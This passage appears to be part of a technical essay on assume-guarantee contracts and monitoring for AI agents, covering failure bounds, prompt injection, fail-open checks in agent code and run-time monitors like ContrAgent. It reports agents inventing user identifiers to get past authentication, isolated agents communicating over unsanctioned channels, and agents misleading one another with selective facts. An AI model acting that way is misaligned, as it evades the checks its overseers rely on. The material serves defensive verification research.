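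### Adding up the failures

The formula p₁ + p₂ − 1 looks odd, but it becomes simpler in terms of failures. Let component i break its contract with a probability of at most eᵢ. The contracts together imply the safety property, so whenever the system fails, at least one component must have broken its contract. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

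P(system fails) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The probability that at least one component fails is at most the sum of the components' individual failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. If two components each fail 1% of the time, the sum is 2%. The probability that at least one fails is 1.99% if the failures are independent, 1% if the components always fail together and 2% if they never do.

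Independence matters when somebody claims a system failure rate lower than the sum of its components' failure rates. Two cameras that each fail 1% of the time would both fail only 0.01% of the time if their failures were independent, but in fog they may both fail at once.

Now take a system of 20 services, and suppose that it calls each one 1,000 times in the course of a large task. That makes 20,000 calls. To keep the probability of failure for the whole task below 1%, it is enough for each call to fail with a probability of at most

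0.01 / 20,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one in two million. This is a demanding standard for a learned component, and even a component that meets it needs a lot of testing to show it. If a service fails with probability e on each trial, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a service with a failure rate above 5 × 10⁻⁷ would pass all the trials less than 5% of the time:

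(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / e ≈ 6 million

All 6 million trials have to succeed. If one fails, the engineer needs about 9.5 million in total, with no further failures. The trials also have to be independent. A thousand consecutive frames from one video are nearly the same image, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

That figure is for one service. If 20 teams each make a separate claim with 95% confidence, the probability that all 20 are correct may be as low as 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For 95% confidence in all 20 claims together, each team needs about 12 million trials, or 240 million in total.

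Testing the whole system would take far fewer calls. Running 299 tasks without a failure shows with 95% confidence that the system fails on at most 1% of tasks. This takes about 300,000 calls to each service, compared with 6 million or more for testing the services separately. Separate tests need more calls because they have to show that each service causes only its small share of the allowed failures, not just that the total is small.

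So dividing a system into parts saves work only when proofs or reliable guarantees can replace some of the tests, as in the braking example. A service with a proof adds nothing to the sum of failure rates. If 18 of the 20 services were ordinary programs with proofs, the other two could each fail five times in a million calls, and about 600,000 successful trials would be enough for each. Requirements like those for TaxiNet also help, because only errors that could do harm count as failures.

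### When the conditions change

All these figures apply to the conditions under which the tests were run. Suppose a service always fails on one type of input, which makes up one in 10 million calls during testing. Its failure rate is 10⁻⁷, which is below the limit, and it has about a 55% chance of passing 6 million trials without encountering that input. The service later gets new users, and that input now makes up one in 1,000 of their calls. The failure rate rises to 10⁻³, which is 2,000 times the limit. The bound no longer applies, even though the service has not changed and the tests were done correctly. Researchers call such a change in inputs a distribution shift.

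The effect was large for TaxiNet. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues separated Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network placed the heading in the correct one of three intervals for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

They then built a separate model for each kind of light. For each true position and heading, they counted how often the network gave each possible report. They combined these frequencies with the controller and the aircraft's motion to get the probability of moving from any state to any other in one step. A scenario is a fixed number of steps, here 20, in one kind of light. They summarised each scenario by giving, for every starting state, the probability of failing during it and the probability of ending in each state.

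These summaries are easy to combine. Suppose that an aircraft that starts a scenario in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 and ends in state 2 with probability 0.2. If it starts in state 2, it fails with probability 0.1. The probability that it fails at some point during two such scenarios, starting in state 1, is

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

For TaxiNet, the researchers calculated the worst-case probability of failure over two scenarios. They assumed at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead.

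| Light | Worst-case probability of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed as in the full set of images | 30.7% |

An engineer who tested only in bright light would underestimate the risk in the dark by a factor of about 18. Testing on all the images together gives 30.7%, which is far too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Watson and colleagues warn that the probabilities come from a very simplified model and should not be taken literally. The difference between light and dark is more trustworthy than any individual figure because it also appears directly in the network's accuracy.

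They also give a rule for conditions that change unpredictably. Suppose some requirement on the starting state ensures that every type of scenario fails with a probability of at most ε. If the aircraft always meets the same requirement again at the end of a scenario, provided it has not failed, then k scenarios in any order fail with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For a mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they could prove this with ε = 0.306. After five scenarios the bound is already 84%, which is useless as a safety guarantee. The analysis does show a remedy, which is to use the system only in bright light. The light then becomes an explicit assumption that a light sensor can check. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought to list and collect images for, so a bound for bright and dark taxiways does not apply to one covered in snow.

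Other services in a system can also change the conditions a service runs under. Vin and colleagues say that when developers change one component, they need to test or verify only that component again. This is true if the other contracts hold for every permitted input, which is why an engineer can replace a block on a chip without rechecking its neighbours. It is too optimistic if those contracts have only been tested. Suppose an update makes the price-lookup service return longer product descriptions, which its contract allows. The service that chooses between offers has passed 6 million trials, but all of them used the old version's short descriptions. Its failure rate on the long ones is unknown, so somebody has to test it again even though its own code has not changed.

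## Language models as components

In the coarsest model, TaxiNet could give only nine reports, so the researchers could work out which were safe in each situation. But a service like the household's purchasing planner reads and writes ordinary text, so nobody can list every message it might receive or every reply it might give.

### What free text changes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible messages of 1,000 tokens, and many models accept far longer ones. There are even more possible camera images, but changing a few pixels rarely changes what a picture shows. In text, adding a single "not" can reverse the correct answer, while a complete rewording may leave it the same. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*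 that existing methods can certify a model against small changes to its tokens, but not against changes that preserve the meaning of a whole plan.

A language model can also treat data as instructions, whereas the packet buffer only moves 64 bits from one place to another. The model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and it may follow instructions in the web page. This is called prompt injection. To rule it out by contract, the engineer would have to assume that no web page contains instructions to the planner. No component can discharge that assumption, because anyone can write a web page.

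A language model can give different replies to the same request because the software usually picks each token partly at random. This variation alone doesn't prevent a proof, as black-boxed blocks show. But the model could produce almost any text, so a contract that covered every possible reply would guarantee almost nothing. It is also difficult to estimate how often the model goes wrong, because each step of an agent's run depends on the text before it, so the steps are not independent trials.

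Finally, developers often build many services on one model. Updating the model changes all of them at once, whereas replacing a buffer on a chip leaves the other blocks unchanged. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the contracts carry over, but someone has to estimate every probability again from new runs. For the 20 services in the last section, that could mean repeating all 240 million test calls.

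### What programs check around a model call

If the model can't provide a guarantee, the program that calls it has to. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well real programs do this in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including the coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. In the systems' combined 13.4 million lines of code, the researchers found 496 call sites, places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply.

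A reply may contain several outputs, such as an action to take and a note to store. Of the 917 outputs in the study, 48% can determine what the program does next or be run as code. Of those, 73% go only to the program or another model, so no person sees them first.

The study distinguishes three levels of assurance. The purchasing system can illustrate all of them.

| Level | Example | How it can fail |
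| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked of the model | The planner's instructions say "never spend more than $100" | The model makes a mistake or obeys injected text |
| Checked by code | The payment program refuses a request that exceeds the limit | The check has a bug |
| Impossible for lack of the capability | The planner has no access to the bank account | The isolation has a hole |

Weng and colleagues say that a constraint at the last level does not fail at all, but this assumes that the isolation works.

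The programs imposed 5,017 constraints. Code checked 70.5% of them, 7.6% held because the model lacked the capability to violate them, and the rest were only instructions to the model. Code could easily have checked 268 of those instructions. For example, a stock-trading system tells its model to choose at most eight indicators from a list of exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

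Reading the code shows which checks exist but not which are missing. The researchers therefore used four AI agents, all running on the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The first read the code and described the job of each call site without mentioning its checks. The second, which had no access to the code, derived an expected contract from that description. The third extracted the constraints the code enforces, and the fourth compared them with the expected contract. People reviewed the results of every step.

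| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Call sites with code checks both before and after the call | 82% |
| Expected constraints that the program does not fully meet | 63% |
| The same, for constraints on the model's reply | 72% |
| Call sites that satisfy their whole expected contract | 5.3% |

Most of the unmet constraints had some check, but it covered only certain values or paths through the program. STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic if the reply starts with "No". If the model replies "no" in lower case, STORM approves the topic. Gemini CLI has an optional safety check that asks a model whether an action complies with a policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or never arrives, the program allows the action.

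The 5.3% is a strict measure because a program had to meet every constraint in its expected contract. The median contract had four, and a program that met each one 37% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all four only 0.37⁴ ≈ 1.9% of the time. The figure also depends on what counts as an expected constraint. Language models wrote the expected contracts, and three of the study's authors reviewed them. The reviewers corrected errors and mostly agreed with one another, but agreeing with a proposed list is easier than writing the same list from scratch. Details of the code could also have influenced the agent's description of each job. Reviewers found this in 48 descriptions, and excluding them changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point.

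The run-time tests are better evidence because they show which gaps matter. Of the 1,697 unmet constraints, the researchers ruled out 83% as threats, often because another check stopped the bad value or nothing important used it. For 114, enforcing the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed a path to real harm. These 114 came from 60 underlying weaknesses, and the researchers triggered 38 of them. Some could be triggered without an attacker. In one system, for example, the model chose a tool that was not on its list of candidates in all five runs.

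Weng and colleagues then wrote a small patch for each of the 38 mechanisms that enforced the missing constraint in code. The patches stopped every original exploit but completely blocked only 23 of the mechanisms. The other 15 still carried some risk, in some cases because a full fix would have to judge what a text means and in others because the system had no strong sandbox. Labelling text as untrusted in the prompt worked less reliably, removing the harmful effect in one of the three mechanisms on which it was tried.

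Of the 22 mechanisms that never triggered, 15 failed because the model or its provider's safety layer refused to produce the harmful value, which the program itself would have accepted. These tests used a single model, and a different one might produce the value, so a routine model update could remove this protection even if nobody changes the program.

### Contracts over tool calls

An agent's text affects the outside world only when a program acts on it, usually through a tool call. A tool call is a structured request, such as "issue a refund", with named fields for the customer and the amount. A contract can describe such calls precisely even when it can't describe the text that led to them.

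*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a run-time monitor that enforces contracts of this kind. An engineer builds each contract from simple tests, such as "the agent calls the refund tool" or "the amount is at most $42", and combines them with words like "always", "until" and "eventually". The software turns the contract into a small state machine and checks calls without using a language model, so the same sequence of calls always gets the same verdict.

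Suppose a contract requires an approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent gets an approval and then proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before the refund tool runs and tells the agent why. During a run, each contract has one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| ACTIVE | Neither the assumption nor the guarantee has permanently failed |
| FAIL | The guarantee has permanently failed, and the assumption has not |
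| IDLE | The assumption has permanently failed |

The monitor steps in on both FAIL and IDLE. This is safer than using the formula A ⇒ G, which would let the agent do anything once its surroundings broke the assumption. But when ContrAgent scores a finished run, it returns IDLE whenever the assumption is false for the run as a whole. This excuses an agent that broke its guarantee before the assumption failed, like the buffer that overflowed in cycle 10 although its producer didn't misbehave until cycle 50.

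Liveness is simpler here than on a chip because an agent's session ends. A contract that requires a confirmation after every refund stays ACTIVE while the confirmation is pending and changes to FAIL if the session ends without one. The monitor can remind the agent to send the confirmation but cannot force it to.

The researchers tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The rules permitted some tasks and forbade others.

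| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules given | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

They then switched to a weaker model. With the rules in the prompt, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45%. With ContrAgent, it stayed at 98%, but the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 68%.

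Xiao and colleagues also applied the contracts to 5,435 recorded unsafe runs on the same benchmark, and ContrAgent detected only about 75% of them. The researchers attribute the runs it missed to rules that the contracts did not cover.

In another test, which used recorded prompt-injection attacks on 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. It blocked tool calls whose target, such as an email address, had first appeared in untrusted text and was not a legitimate target for the task. But the researchers took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real user would not have. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only changed the agent's answer to the user.

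A violation count also depends heavily on which rules the contracts include. On one benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the field, but broke at least one rule on every one of those tasks. The main cause was a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the model completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three fields with no violation in any attempt.

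Nobody outside the project appears to have repeated these tests, and ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of its three authors work. But Weng and colleagues also found that enforcing a rule in code works better than asking the model to follow it.

### Does an agent need three layers?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods. A language model writes the plan, which then has to pass through three layers of checks.

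| Layer | What it checks | When it has the information | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | The plan follows the request and the rules | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Rejects a plan to enter a room during a rest period |
| Operational | The robot has approval to act in these conditions | After it has observed them | Cancels the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is taking place |
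| Functional | Each movement is physically safe | While the robot moves | Stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor |

Each layer has a probabilistic contract, and its guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. The probability that all three guarantees hold is

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

where p_U is the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, p_O|U is the probability that the operational layer's holds given that the user layer's does, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional layer's holds given both. If each factor is 99%, the result is about 97.0%.

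The argument about timing is sound. Nobody can check a plan at noon against a resident who will step into the corridor at two. Some checks therefore have to happen later than others, but that doesn't show they need separate layers, because one monitor could run throughout the task and use each piece of information as it arrives. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a monitor would contain the same three stages. That may be true, but it makes the claim much weaker, since almost any design that checks the right things at the right times would then count as having three layers. The number three also comes from how they divide up safety. The purchasing system has no moving parts, so a layer for physical movement would have little to check.

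The connection between the layers is a bigger concern. The user layer has to guarantee that the plan does what the caregiver meant and is ethically acceptable, which is the hardest of the three guarantees to specify or measure. Read strictly, the contracts make the other two layers depend on this guarantee. If the plan misinterprets the request, the operational layer's assumption is false and its contract guarantees nothing, so the functional layer can't rely on it. But a robot should avoid hitting residents whether or not it has understood its instructions. The payment program is safer in this respect because it assumes nothing about the planner.

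Bensalem and colleagues partly address this by proposing contracts that degrade gradually, so that a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly. This requires measuring how far a plan is from an acceptable one. Engineers can do this for quantities such as speed or distance, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has a suitable measure for meaning. Their position paper uses illustrative estimates in its worked example, so it doesn't show how well the architecture would work in practice.

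### Services that share a model

Bensalem and colleagues also warn that a single weakness in a language model could make every layer that uses it fail at once. The same is true of services. Suppose the household's planner places a fraudulent order in 1% of tasks, and a second service reviews each order and misses 1% of the fraudulent ones. If the errors were independent, a fraudulent order would get through in only 0.01% of tasks. But if both services use the same model, a web page that fools the planner may well fool the reviewer too. If it always does, a fraudulent order gets through in 1% of tasks, 100 times as often. To find the real figure, the engineer has to test the reviewer on the orders that the planner got wrong, not just on ordinary fraud.

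The bound that adds up the services' failure rates still holds when their failures are correlated, because it doesn't require independence. If the services always fail together, the bound is higher than the actual failure rate.

Bensalem and colleagues write that when failures are positively correlated, assuming independence overestimates the "joint failure probability". This is right if they mean the probability that at least one layer fails. But assuming independence underestimates the probability that every layer fails, which is the one that matters when a second service is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes.

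The sum bound still depends on the individual failure rates being correct. A model update, or a newly discovered form of prompt injection, could raise all of them at once. If the rates of 20 services all rose from 0.05% to 5%, the sum would rise from 1% to 100%, and the bound would no longer rule out any failure rate.

Using different models for different services should help, but Bensalem and colleagues expect some correlation to remain, because leading models are trained on much of the same data and every layer processes the same plan. A check that uses no language model avoids more of this correlation. In the robot example, the check could be a controller based on a separate model of the robot's motion. In the household example, it is the payment program.

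### Channels that nobody declared

The proof rules require components to interact only through their declared interfaces, which is harder to ensure with agents than with blocks on a chip. Agents often share files, memory or a network connection, or pass text to one another, and a monitor on one interface can't detect what passes through another.

Even a declared channel can carry more than its designer intended. Weng and colleagues found six systems in which models pass text to one another in chains, one of them 12 steps long. In such a chain, an injected instruction can affect a decision several calls later. ContrAgent can recognise an untrusted email address if the agent copies it exactly, but it doesn't track information that the model has rewritten. It also relies on the surrounding software to report every event accurately.

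Isolation can also fail in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other through an unsanctioned channel. Every local proof may then still be correct, but the combined proof describes a different system from the one running.

Agents can also mislead one another over permitted channels. Bensalem and colleagues describe attacks in which several agents supply true but selective facts that lead another agent to a false conclusion. No single message contains a forbidden instruction, so a filter that checks messages one by one may find nothing wrong. Bensalem and colleagues suggest another layer that traces each instruction back to a person with the authority to give it, but they leave multi-agent systems to future work. Xiao and colleagues also leave contracts between agents to future work.

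Dantas and colleagues list multi-agent verification among ten open problems. Only two of the 38 studies in their review verify multi-agent systems, and both treat all the agents as one combined machine. Dantas and colleagues propose research on assume-guarantee contracts between agents. None of these works provides a general framework for composing such contracts.

Part of the difficulty is computational. Even with a finite model of each agent, checking a property of all the agents together is PSPACE-complete in the size of those models. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and every known method can take exponential time. This is essentially the state explosion problem again. With agents, somebody must also produce the finite models before any checking can start.

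A harder question is whether a group of agents could achieve a goal by working together, whatever the other agents do. Dantas and colleagues point out that this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always answer it, when the agents remember everything they have observed but can't fully observe one another's state. They consider this the realistic case because language-model agents don't see each other's internal reasoning.

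The undecidability result is less of a problem for contracts, because a contract proof only has to show that no trace violates the property. If the payment program enforces its limit on every trace, no group of agents can exceed the limit by cooperating, as long as they have no other way to pay. The result matters when some traces do lead to harm and the engineer wants to know whether the agents could deliberately bring one about.

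### What code can still guarantee

Narrow permissions and checks enforced in code still allow useful contracts for some properties, even if the model behind a service is unreliable. As with the spending limit, the engineer proves that the program acting on the model's replies has the property.

| Code can guarantee that | Code cannot generally guarantee that |
| --- | --- |
| Total payments stay below a limit | The purchases are what the user wanted |
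| Every refund follows an approval | The customer's reason for the refund is true |
| Emails go only to listed addresses | An email is accurate and reveals no secrets |
| An agent uses only the tools it has been given | It uses them for the right purpose |
| A reply contains one of the allowed values | The value is the correct one |

A program can directly read the properties on the left, which concern amounts, counts, permissions, fixed lists and the order of events. The properties on the right depend on meaning or on facts outside the system. Guarantees about the left-hand properties still hold after a model update, because the proof does not rely on the model's behaviour. They do require that the agent has no undeclared way around the check.

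People usually write rules in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into a form that code can check. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do much better. If a translation is wrong, the monitor will enforce the wrong rule. Xiao and colleagues used a language model to help write ContrAgent's contracts and had people inspect them before use.

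Blocking actions can also make an agent much less useful, as it did in the study of transactions that Dantas and colleagues reviewed. The agents in that study, which ran on two fairly small models, often responded to being blocked by inventing user identifiers to get past the authentication check. Agent-C, another system in the survey, makes the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Enforcement therefore doesn't have to make an agent less useful, although Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low in both cases.

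Code could detect the invented identifiers by comparing each identifier with the real customer records. Dantas and colleagues recommend this check, but none of the systems they reviewed included it.
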